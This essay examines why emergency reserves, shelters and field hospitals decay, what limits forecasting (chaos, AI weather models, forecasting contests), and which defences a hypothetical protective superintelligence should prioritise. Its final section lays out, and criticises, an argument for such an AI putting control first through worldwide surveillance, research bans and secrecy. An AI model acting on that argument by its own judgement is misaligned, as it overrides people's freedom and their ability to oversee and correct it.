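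No disaster required the hospitals in the next few years. In 2011, with the state deep in deficit, Governor Jerry Brown cut the $1.7 million a year that paid for fresh supplies and for workers to set up the hospitals. A state legislator objected in *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) that neglected field hospitals were almost useless, because staff would have to test and recalibrate the equipment before treating anyone. The Idyllwild Town Crier (2013) reported that by March 2013 the administration had no plan to maintain the hospitals the following year and had already moved the only one in southern California to save money.

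The upkeep would have taken almost 11 years to equal the purchase price, so the saving was small. Some of the wider reserve survived. KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye* reports that the state released 21 million N95s during Covid-19, some of them past their expiry date. Federal health officials allowed hospitals to use certain expired models when supplies ran short, so even a neglected stock was of some use.

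### How America ran out of masks

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, shrank because it was not refilled after use. It distributed 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Manufacturers urged immediate restocking that summer, but the stockpile held only about 13 million N95s when Covid-19 arrived, Fortune (2020) reported.

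*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) traces the reserve's poor readiness to duties that grew faster than its budget. Congress created the reserve in 1998, mainly for chemical and biological attacks, and later governments added influenza, hurricanes and Ebola. Another agency bought new drugs for it, but the reserve's managers had to store them and replace them as they expired, so every addition raised yearly costs while the budget stayed roughly flat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran the reserve until 2018, and officials told the auditors that they could not request more money for it without cutting other CDC programmes.

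Experts therefore advised the managers to leave masks to the market and spend on things that hospitals could not buy quickly. Hospitals also relied on the market, keeping little stock because suppliers normally delivered whatever they needed. Each decision was sensible on its own, but together they made everyone depend on the same factories, many of them abroad, in the same month.

The safeguards against such gaps had lapsed too. The law required an annual review of the reserve's contents, but the last review before the pandemic covered the 2016 stock, and the committee responsible did not meet from 2018 to 2020. A large exercise in August 2019 showed that the country would struggle to replace masks in a pandemic. The health department circulated the findings in January 2020, the month of the first American Covid-19 cases.

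The staff, by contrast, had kept their skills. They had very little relevant stock, but they delivered about 90 per cent of it to the states in two weeks that March, including some 12 million N95s.

### Shelters and grain after the Cold War

Governments often dismantle a defence when the threat seems to have gone away. In the early 1960s the American government stocked public fallout shelters with water, medical kits and crackers. It stopped adding supplies within the decade, and by the mid-1970s many of the crackers were rancid. By 2006, when workers inspecting the Brooklyn Bridge found a forgotten store of about 350,000 crackers, the country no longer had a working shelter programme.

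Germany decided in 2007 to give up its remaining public shelters. When it halted the process after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it had fewer than 600 left, with room for about half a million of its 84 million people. The United States sold the last wheat in its emergency food reserve in 2008 and kept the proceeds as cash. Cash doesn't spoil or need grain storage, but it can't buy grain from countries that have banned exports.

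Sweden had dismantled its Cold War food reserves by the early 2000s and is now rebuilding them. Jordbruksaktuellt's *Beredskapslager på plats i norr* reports the first new grain stores in the north of the country. People can't eat unmilled grain for long, so the authorities have had to start buying a mill as well (Jordbruksaktuellt, *Nästa steg i beredskapsarbetet i norr*). They also plan to store freeze-dried food in the north (Karlgren, 2026, *Nu ska vi lagra frystorkad mat i Norrland*). Grocery shops in the four northernmost counties can apply for up to 1 million kronor each for backup generators, from a total of 90 million (Nyheter24, 2026, *Miljonstöd ska säkra mataffärer i norr vid kris*). A country that abandons a reserve can thus lose the equipment around it, which may take longer to replace than the grain.

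Other European governments are rebuilding too. Tellyn (2026), in *For Europe, food security becomes national security*, attributes this to cyberattacks, warnings of extreme weather, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. In November 2026 a Swedish supermarket had to throw away its frozen food after hackers raised its freezers to 50 degrees Celsius. Dried food and grain are less convenient, but hackers can't spoil them. In September the Nordic countries agreed to cooperate on emergency supplies, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nordisk deklaration om försörjningsberedskap undertecknad* (2026).

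The European Commission's *EU stockpiling strategy* (2025) concedes that the European Union has no proper overview of what its members hold. The Commission wants a network of governments to share lists of essential goods and methods for rotating stock and tracking expiry dates. It also wants households to be able to support themselves for at least 72 hours. The harder test is whether any of this will outlast the present wars, since the reserves of the last century were also built out of fear.

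### How long people remember a flood

Budgets shrink partly because the people who remember a disaster retire or die. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) tried to measure this loss of memory from what people did rather than what they said. They chose seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They identified 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before or the 50 years after one of these floods, and measured how high each stood above the nearest watercourse.

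In the first 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, they moved back down to about the usual pre-flood height. A larger sample showed no significant change over the following 50 years. The researchers conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations.

The pattern is suggestive, but the explanation is less certain. Fanta and colleagues had planned to compare the Vltava basin with the rest of the Czech lands, where the floods should have had less influence, but settlers outside the basin moved uphill even more. The same floods probably struck much of that area too, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison. They also accept that people may have remembered the danger but decided that daily access to water was worth the risk of a disaster every century or so. The safer sites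 might also have been full as the population grew.

Memory can last longer if people give it a fixed form. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, people learn from a traditional story and song called *smong* to run for the hills if the sea withdraws after an earthquake. The tradition comes from a tsunami in 1907. When the next great tsunami struck in 2004, about seven of the island's 78,000 people died. Warnings carved in stone can also work. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, survivors of a tsunami in 1933 put up a stone with a warning not to build below it, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of the houses. But people in many other Japanese towns built below similar stones.

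*Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years, only one of which stayed in public memory. This may be because German towns had marked its height on prominent buildings, though it may also have been the most memorable flood to begin with.

Settlers who moved uphill protected their descendants more dependably than any story could, because their villages stayed on higher ground even if their grandchildren forgot why. The years just after a disaster may therefore be the best time to build defences that don't depend on people remembering it.

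### Blind fish and spare genes

Natural selection also maintains only what living things use. The Mexican tetra, a small river fish, has relatives in dark caves whose eyes begin to form in the embryo and then waste away. In a river, a fish that inherits a damaged eye gene sees badly and tends to leave fewer offspring, which keeps the damage rare, but in a dark cave a fish with the same damage does as well as any other. Biologists call this relaxed selection.

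The arithmetic is the same as for the untested generator. If mutation disables a gene in one of every 100,000 copies per generation and selection no longer removes the damage, about 63 per cent of copies can be expected to be broken after 100,000 generations. Selection may also have directly favoured blindness in cavefish, because sight uses energy. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) estimates that sight takes up about 15 per cent of the resting energy of a young one-gram fish. Similarly, the upkeep of California's hospitals was cut to free up money.

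A spare gene raises the same problem as a spare generator. If two genes do the same job, an organism that loses one is no worse off, so mutations should gradually destroy one of them. Nowak and colleagues (1997), in *Evolution of genetic redundancy*, worked out when both can last. If the two genes work equally well and mutate equally often, chance eventually removes one. Both can last if one works better but also mutates more often. They can also last if the spare has a second job that the organism needs, as long as mutations that remove only its backup role are rarer than mutations that disable the main gene. The spare can also last if the main gene often fails during an individual's development even without a mutation, because many organisms then need the backup.

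People can keep an emergency defence from decaying by giving it an everyday use or by making sure that they need it often. But an everyday use tends to maintain only the parts it relies on. If drivers park in a shelter every day, someone will repair the lights, but the air filters can fail without inconveniencing anyone.

### Everyday use and its limits

Finland relies heavily on dual use of its shelters. It has about 50,500 of them, with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, and many serve as car parks, sports halls or swimming pools. Owners of large new buildings must include a shelter and be able to clear it for use within 72 hours. Daily visitors notice leaks and broken doors, and their fees pay for part of the upkeep.

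Everyday use of a structure for one purpose does not test whether it works for another. In 1976 the Swiss city of Lucerne opened a motorway tunnel that could also shelter 20,000 people behind blast doors. Testing the shelter meant closing the motorway, so the authorities held only one large exercise, in 1987, which revealed serious problems in converting the road into living space. In 2006 they reduced the shelter's capacity to 2,000.

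Rotating stock through everyday use keeps some reserves fresh. Switzerland requires importers and other companies to hold several months' supply of staples such as grain, sugar and cooking oil. The companies sell the oldest stock in the normal course of business and replace it, so little spoils. This works well for food because people eat it anyway, but it works badly for a drug against a disease that nobody has, or for masks if a reserve holds many years' worth of normal demand.

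Manufacturers can also keep production lines in use. The European Union pays for what EUbusiness calls "ever-warm capacity" to make medical countermeasures in an emergency. Unlike stockpiles, this capacity does not expire, though factories may run short of raw materials during the crisis in which they are needed.

### Laws, levies and drills

Switzerland and Finland protect preparedness from yearly budget disputes. Swiss law has required shelters since the 1960s. A small charge on energy, rather than general tax revenue, funds Finland's emergency supply agency, which keeps at least six months' supply of grain. Both systems survived the end of the Cold War, when most of their neighbours abandoned theirs.

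Both countries had lapses. Switzerland gave up its emergency reserve of ethanol at the end of 2018 and ran short of alcohol for disinfectant in the spring of 2020. Its parliament also nearly ended the duty to build shelters in 2011, but kept it after the Fukushima disaster. Finland was right to keep an emergency reserve, but it had not maintained its masks, and many were past their expiry date when it opened the store in March 2020. The supply agency then bought masks from China that proved unfit for hospitals, and its director resigned.

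Laws that require institutions to keep their own stockpiles move the cost out of the public budget but don't guarantee compliance. California now requires hospitals to hold three months' supply of protective equipment, according to KFF Health News, which should work if inspectors check the supplies. Officials let the annual review of the American stockpile lapse even though the law required it.

An endowment could pay for upkeep without needing budget approval each year. At a return of 3 per cent above inflation, California would have needed about 57 million dollars to maintain its mobile hospitals forever, three times what it paid for them. Governments seldom mention this cost when they announce a defence. A government in deficit may also be tempted to spend a large fund with no visible purpose, so an endowment is safest if people outside the government control it.

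Drills maintain skills and reveal faults, as in Lucerne and in the American exercise of 2019. Neither drill did much good until someone paid to fix the faults it revealed. Officials learn more from unannounced drills than from announced ones, because staff who know the date can make sure that everything works on that day.

### Lasting for centuries

A defence with a 1 per cent chance of being abandoned each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require a yearly risk of about one in a thousand, and few government programmes are that secure. An AI custodian might lose less knowledge than a ministry does, but it would also need power and replacement parts.

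It would be more realistic to expect lapses and keep them short. Golay's formula for repairable machines applies here too. A defence that lapses after 50 years on average and takes ten years to restore is missing about 17 per cent of the time. If people can restore it within a year, the figure falls to 2 per cent. Drawings, spare tools and a few trained people are cheap to keep compared with a full reserve and can greatly shorten the gap.

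The Ise shrine in Japan has survived because carpenters have rebuilt its main wooden buildings about every 20 years since 690, often enough for older workers to teach younger ones. They resumed the work after war interrupted it for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Chinese officials in the eighteenth century kept the grain in public granaries fresh by selling about three tenths of it each spring and buying more after the harvest. The granaries fed people through severe famines but deteriorated as administration weakened, because regular buying and selling also gives dishonest officials regular opportunities to steal.

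Some defences, such as high ground and thick earth walls, need no upkeep and so do not depend on officials, but there are fewer of these than one might hope. The builders of the Svalbard seed vault chose Arctic permafrost partly so that the seeds would stay frozen if the power failed. In 2016, after unusually warm weather, meltwater ran into the entrance tunnel. It did not reach the seeds, but Norway had to rebuild the tunnel about a decade after the vault opened. The seeds also age, so gene banks must eventually grow new ones.

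The oldest Dutch water boards, which maintain dikes and drainage, date from the thirteenth century and still collect their own taxes. They have a legal duty and a secure income. Neglect also becomes obvious faster than it would in a bunker, because much of the land they protect would soon flood without pumping.

For a refuge, the closest equivalent is a community that lives there and depends on its own farms and workshops. Its people would test their equipment by using it, whereas the occupants of a sealed bunker would discover faults in theirs after the doors had closed. An inhabited island can still lose abilities that trade makes unnecessary. New Zealand, one of the strongest candidates for an island refuge, closed its only oil refinery in 2022 because imported fuel was cheaper.

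## How far a superintelligence could extend prediction

A protective superintelligence would need fewer standing defences if it could foresee more disasters. How many more it could foresee depends on why people fail to foresee them, because greater intelligence helps with some causes of surprise much more than others.

### Missing data, missing concepts and tiny differences

An epidemic can surprise people for three reasons. They may lack data, because nobody has sampled the bats that carry the virus. They may lack a concept, as doctors did when they assumed every infectious agent contained genetic material and so never considered that a misshapen protein could spread disease. Or the outcome may depend on tiny differences, such as whether the first person infected catches a particular flight.

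A superintelligence could extract more information from existing data than people do, for example by finding a faint asteroid in old pictures of the sky. But it could not discover an asteroid that no telescope has recorded by reasoning alone. Better reasoning might also rule out some of the rival models of how chemicals cause cancer, but choosing among the rest would still require experiments. It could design better instruments and experiments, though these would take time to build and run.

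A superintelligence could help more when people fail to foresee a catastrophe because they lack the right concept. In 1967 the British mathematician J. S. Griffith suggested how a protein alone might cause scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. Experiments had just shown that the infectious agent survived radiation that should have destroyed genetic material. Strong evidence for such proteins, now called prions, came only in the 1980s, when a similar disease broke out among British cattle. Griffith needed one puzzling result and a new idea. A superintelligence might have had the idea sooner, then asked whether farmers could spread such a disease by feeding cattle the remains of other animals.

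Intelligence helps least when the outcome depends on tiny differences.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued that chaos sets a limit on prediction that no intelligence can overcome. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecaster soon loses nearly all the information in the original measurement. This can happen even when the system's rules are simple and fully known.

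Heninger's example is a simplified pinball table with three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, at least L = 5 centimetres apart. Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance δ apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions, so they leave at an angle of at least 2δ/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk they are at least 2Lδ/R apart, which is five times the original distance. After N collisions the gap is therefore

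δ_N ≥ (2L/R)ᴺ × δ₀ = 5ᴺ × δ₀

where δ₀ is the uncertainty in the ball's position at the start. Once the gap exceeds the radius of a disk, a forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Uncertainty at the start | Collisions until it exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 8 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 12 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only about four collisions, because the error grows about fivefold with each collision and log 1,000 / log 5 is about 4.3. Twelve collisions is close to the physical limit. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width would make its speed less certain, and the forecast would fail at about the same point.

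Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, though they accept that this is unsettled. If they are right, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict years ahead which leader will start a war.

### Playing well without predicting

Heninger also claimed that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan to do consistently well. Critics answered that pinball itself is a counterexample, because experts play far better than beginners without predicting more bounces. As Heninger describes, experts catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

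People can also suppress chaos or instability. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls at the slightest touch, but it stays up if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, and this requires no forecast. Frequent small corrections can similarly replace a long-range prediction if the controller can reach the system and act quickly enough.

Another reply is that statistics often remain predictable when individual events do not. A casino can predict its yearly profit without being able to predict any single spin of the roulette wheel. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems. They add that some systems can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start, and that in others the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Past averages would then be a poor guide to how such systems will behave.

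Critics also say that, by this argument, humans should have achieved very little, since chaos is common and success requires prediction. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon. This refutes the claim that chaos makes intelligence nearly useless, but Heninger and Johnson made the weaker claim that superintelligence is not omniscience. The pinball calculation establishes that weaker claim, but it does not show how much predictable structure people have yet to find.

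Chaos mostly makes it hard to predict when and where a catastrophe will happen, and seldom prevents us from knowing what kinds can happen. Meteorologists can't say which towns a hurricane will hit next September, but they know that hurricanes occur and roughly how strong they can get. The Romans who built the Via Cassia failed to foresee the damage to the lake because they had no concept of it, and a perfect measurement of the water would not have helped them. Chaos therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence conceiving of every kind of catastrophe, but it does mean that some well-understood hazards will always arrive with little warning, so defences against them must already be in place or work very quickly.

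### Weather forecasts from 40 years of data

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system that matters to people. Unlike in pinball, smaller errors in the starting measurements grow faster, because tiny eddies change quickly and disturb larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first thousandfold improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed eight days.

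Even so, forecasters have found more predictability than experts expected. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now need only about 40 years of records, and on many measures they beat the best physics-based simulations. The earlier estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today, but neural networks learn general rules for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

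Tiny errors also do not grow explosively in the AI models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the models' training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A model can learn the average effect of small eddies on large weather systems without following each eddy. In one family of models, a version that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for a version with one-hour steps.

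This is a reason not to treat an estimate of what one method can do as a limit on every method. The limit on prediction remains, however, because the real atmosphere still contains the eddies.

### Storms stronger than any in the records

An AI that learns from past weather might fail when something unprecedented happens. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one version on all the global data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which was a quarter of the data. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical storms of Category 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the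 same amount of data but kept the strong storms. They also trained one version without strong storms from the western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points, for a total of 25 models. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5, the strongest class.

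The models trained on all the data and the control models forecast these storms fairly well, but the models trained without any strong tropical storms did not. The storms they forecast almost stopped strengthening near the limit of the training data, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already past that limit, they predicted that it would weaken. Routine checks would not have revealed this weakness, because these models were as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and nothing in their output signalled a problem.

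Models trained without strong tropical storms from one ocean predicted storms there much better than models trained without them from either ocean, because their training data included similar storms from the other. For three of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, they matched the models trained on all the data. Including strong storms from outside the tropics didn't help in the same way, even though their pressure was just as low, because a different mechanism drives them.

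Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of weather, and research since then has been more favourable to AI. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading physics-based model still beat AI models that give a single best guess. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) explains that the ranking depends on the scoring. The physics-based model predicts records more often than AI models do, so it does well if researchers count only the cases where a record was broken. AI models generally do better if false alarms count for more than misses.

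Newer AI weather models give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. *Beyond the record* (2026) finds that they outperform leading physics-based systems on most variables, even for weather beyond local historical records, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds something similar for heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with Europe's main physics-based system on tropical storms. The best AI model forecast location better for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, though it still tended to underestimate peak winds.

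These findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary in another, so global training data may include something similar, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms everywhere from their training data. A hazard that nobody has listed would be even further from past experience, since their models had at least been trained on weaker storms. Their result is therefore a good reason to distrust any system that only extends past patterns, especially if it can fail without warning.

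A superintelligence could use the equations of physics as well as past patterns. These equations hold for record storms as well as ordinary ones, so AI can help people explore events that are possible but have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes in the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They found changes that gave the storm a track like that of Sandy in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar possibilities for four other hurricanes. The sensitivity to starting conditions that makes long forecasts unreliable can therefore help identify dangerous outcomes. But the method needs a model of the hazard, so it can only find new examples of known kinds of hazard.

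### Matching the best human forecasters

AI has also caught up with expert humans at estimating the odds of political, economic and scientific events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI systems and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the two were equally good.

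| Season | AI team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams had been equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

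ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on the newer questions.

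A planner choosing between defences has to forecast the effect of each one, such as how much a refuge would change the chance of survival, and this kind of forecast is harder. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The Forecasting Research Institute is now studying cause and effect with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Nobody can replay history this way to check a forecast about refuges.

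These contests provide good evidence that AI can estimate the odds of possibilities someone has already described, but almost none about possibilities missing from the list, because a person or a program has to write each question before anyone can answer it. Forecasters can also do badly on a listed event when a field is changing fast. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of the year. In November, AI helped to produce a computer-checked proof of one. One miss could be bad luck, but he says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

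### Ideas that people did not have

That proof is also some of the best evidence that AI can supply missing concepts. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's AI, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct the next day. Generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, so a proof required ideas they did not have.

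AI can also solve research problems without human help. First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten unpublished problems unaided. The best system solved nine, and every problem was solved by at least one system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he had doubted that language models could produce insights close to the frontiers of human knowledge, but changed his mind partly because they had solved important open problems in mathematics.

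In 2020 a neural network identified halicin, a molecule originally studied as a diabetes treatment, as a promising antibiotic. Its structure is unlike that of existing antibiotics, and it killed many drug-resistant bacteria in laboratory tests. The weather models also learned how small eddies affect large weather systems without anyone giving them the equations.

These discoveries make it likely that a superintelligence could think of many hazards that people have missed. But in mathematics someone had already stated the problem, and a computer or an expert could check the answer. For an unknown hazard, the AI would have to find the question itself. It could probably produce thousands of candidates, but would then need data to tell which were real. Thinking of a hazard is also only the first of the five links in a predictive defence.

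Researchers could test more directly whether AI can foresee new kinds of hazard by borrowing the method of Sun and colleagues. They could train a language model only on texts written before 1930 and ask it to list the dangers of the next hundred years. Ord thinks the scientists of the time would have missed nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, so if the model described either, that would be strong evidence that AI has this ability. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model would have far less text to learn from than modern ones.

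Some hazards will come from inventions that do not exist yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge in detail, because anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. A superintelligence could get around this for human inventions by making the discoveries first and studying their dangers. It could not do the same for its own future discoveries or those of an equally capable rival AI, so some hazards would remain unforeseen as long as either kept inventing.

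## Which defences a protective superintelligence should build

Because some hazards would surprise even a protective superintelligence, or guardian for short, it could not rely on forecasts alone. It could prioritise prediction, resilience, or control, which means restricting what people may do so that fewer surprises can happen. There is a serious argument for each, and all three assume that the guardian is aligned with human interests.

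### The argument for prediction

1. Most catastrophes surprise people because people lack knowledge.
2. A guardian could acquire most of that knowledge in time.
3. Preventing a catastrophe avoids the whole loss, while resilience only limits it.
4. The guardian should therefore put prediction first.

Many surprises come from ignorance, but before the Fukushima disaster, engineers had calculated a tsunami about as high as the real one, and managers did not act. A protective superintelligence could prevent some disasters just by acting on what people already know. More knowledge helps much less when the outcome depends on chaos.

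A guardian also probably would not always learn of dangers in time, especially those from new technology. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out how implausible an atomic bomb would seem to someone who had never heard of one. Two pieces of metal, each safe to carry, destroy a city when someone brings them together in the right way. A few decades before Hiroshima, almost nobody suspected this was possible. A guardian could try to find such dangers first, but its search would produce instructions for new weapons, which it would have to keep secret.

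People would struggle to check a protective superintelligence's warnings. Nielsen observes that if people can describe a route to extinction in detail, discovering it did not require superhuman intelligence. The dangers that only a superintelligence could find might therefore be the hardest to explain. If people acted on a warning and nothing happened, they might never learn whether the danger had been real.

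Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, also puts prevention first. His "Plan A" is to stop a catastrophe at its source, because if that fails, people can still try "Plan B", which is to survive it. He would prepare both plans at once. He expects a global superintelligence to predict all possible catastrophes far in advance, which is too optimistic given the limits of forecasting.

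Even a small gap in prediction matters over a long period. Suppose ten hazards that could kill everyone arise over 1,000 years, and the guardian has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each one. Its chance of blocking all ten is 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). With a 99 per cent chance of blocking each, its chance of blocking all ten would be 90 per cent. The guardian should therefore also prepare for survival, even though preventing a catastrophe is better than surviving it.

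### The argument for resilience

1. Even a guardian will be unable to model some hazards in advance.
2. Nobody can know how many such hazards there are or how likely they are.
3. Extinction is final, so nobody could correct a low estimate afterwards.
4. The guardian should therefore put resilience first.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. That extinction is permanent is a reason to reduce its likelihood by whatever method works best, which might be prediction. Unknown odds do not determine which defence to build either, since different decision rules favour different defences. The argument needs a further premise, that general reserves would save people from a good share of the hazards nobody can model.

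It is reasonable to prepare for ruined harvests or power cuts without predicting their cause, because many hazards have the same effects. This does not work for what Nielsen calls dominant recipes for ruin. A recipe for ruin is a simple, cheap method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage, and a dominant one is extremely hard to defend against whatever other technology exists. An extreme example would be an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about "grey goo", tiny machines that would copy themselves out of the material around them. A food reserve would be useless against either, so people would have to prevent the technology from being developed.

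People can benefit from resilience without trusting the guardian's judgement, an advantage that the argument leaves out. A full granary, for example, feeds people whether or not the guardian's forecasts were right.

### The argument for control

1. If people keep inventing, someone will eventually invent something that devastates civilisation by default.
2. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which invention it will be.
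3. Close monitoring of everyone could stop people from making or using it.
4. This protection would be worth the loss of freedom and discovery.
5. The guardian should therefore put control first.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

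Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists would have guessed the secret or rediscovered it abroad, and nobody could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

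The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless society leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal plans, and no authority can reliably solve the most serious global disputes. People also have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

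The Next Web (2019) lists Nick Bostrom's four possible remedies as restricting technology, making people's motives less diverse, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He emphasises policing and governance for general protection. The policing would require constant surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before the dangerous invention existed. His support for such measures is conditional. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread him, and quotes his statement that the case for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

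Policing would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million would use an easy nuclear weapon, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. For the guardian to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, its chance of missing each one could be no more than about one in 800,000. If it also wrongly accused one person in 100,000 each year, that would be 80,000 innocent people. A superintelligence might achieve this accuracy, since it could watch everyone at once, but no human police force could.

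Knowing what to look for is a harder problem. Cameras in every workplace would have shown people handling asbestos, but not that it would give them cancer decades later. To guard against a hazard nobody had conceived of, the guardian would have to forbid everything it had not shown to be safe. Control therefore depends on prediction more than the argument suggests, and it does nothing about natural hazards such as volcanic eruptions.

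Research bans and worldwide surveillance could do enormous harm. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, notes that quantum mechanics helped lead to nuclear weapons but also to much of modern medicine, materials science and electronics. A guardian that had banned such research would have prevented all of these, including discoveries that people now use to protect themselves. A tyrant who gained control of worldwide surveillance might be impossible to remove, and Turchin reports that many people regard permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk.

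Narrower controls would burden people much less. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. This would restrict one dangerous step and hardly affect most people. Turchin adds that institutions with poor foresight tend to use too much force, and that greater insight allows earlier and gentler action. Better prediction could therefore reduce the need for control.

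### Defence without a central controller

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that help them defend themselves relative to those that help them cause harm, without putting one authority in charge.

In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Buterin discusses four kinds of defensive technology. They are large-scale physical defences such as fortifications and satellite internet, biological defences such as vaccine platforms, defences for computers, and defences for information. He compares their effects to those of geography, which he thinks has shaped politics. Island powers could be open and democratic, while people on the Mongolian steppes had to conquer or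 be conquered. Defensive technology would give everyone some of the protection that a few people got from seas and mountains.

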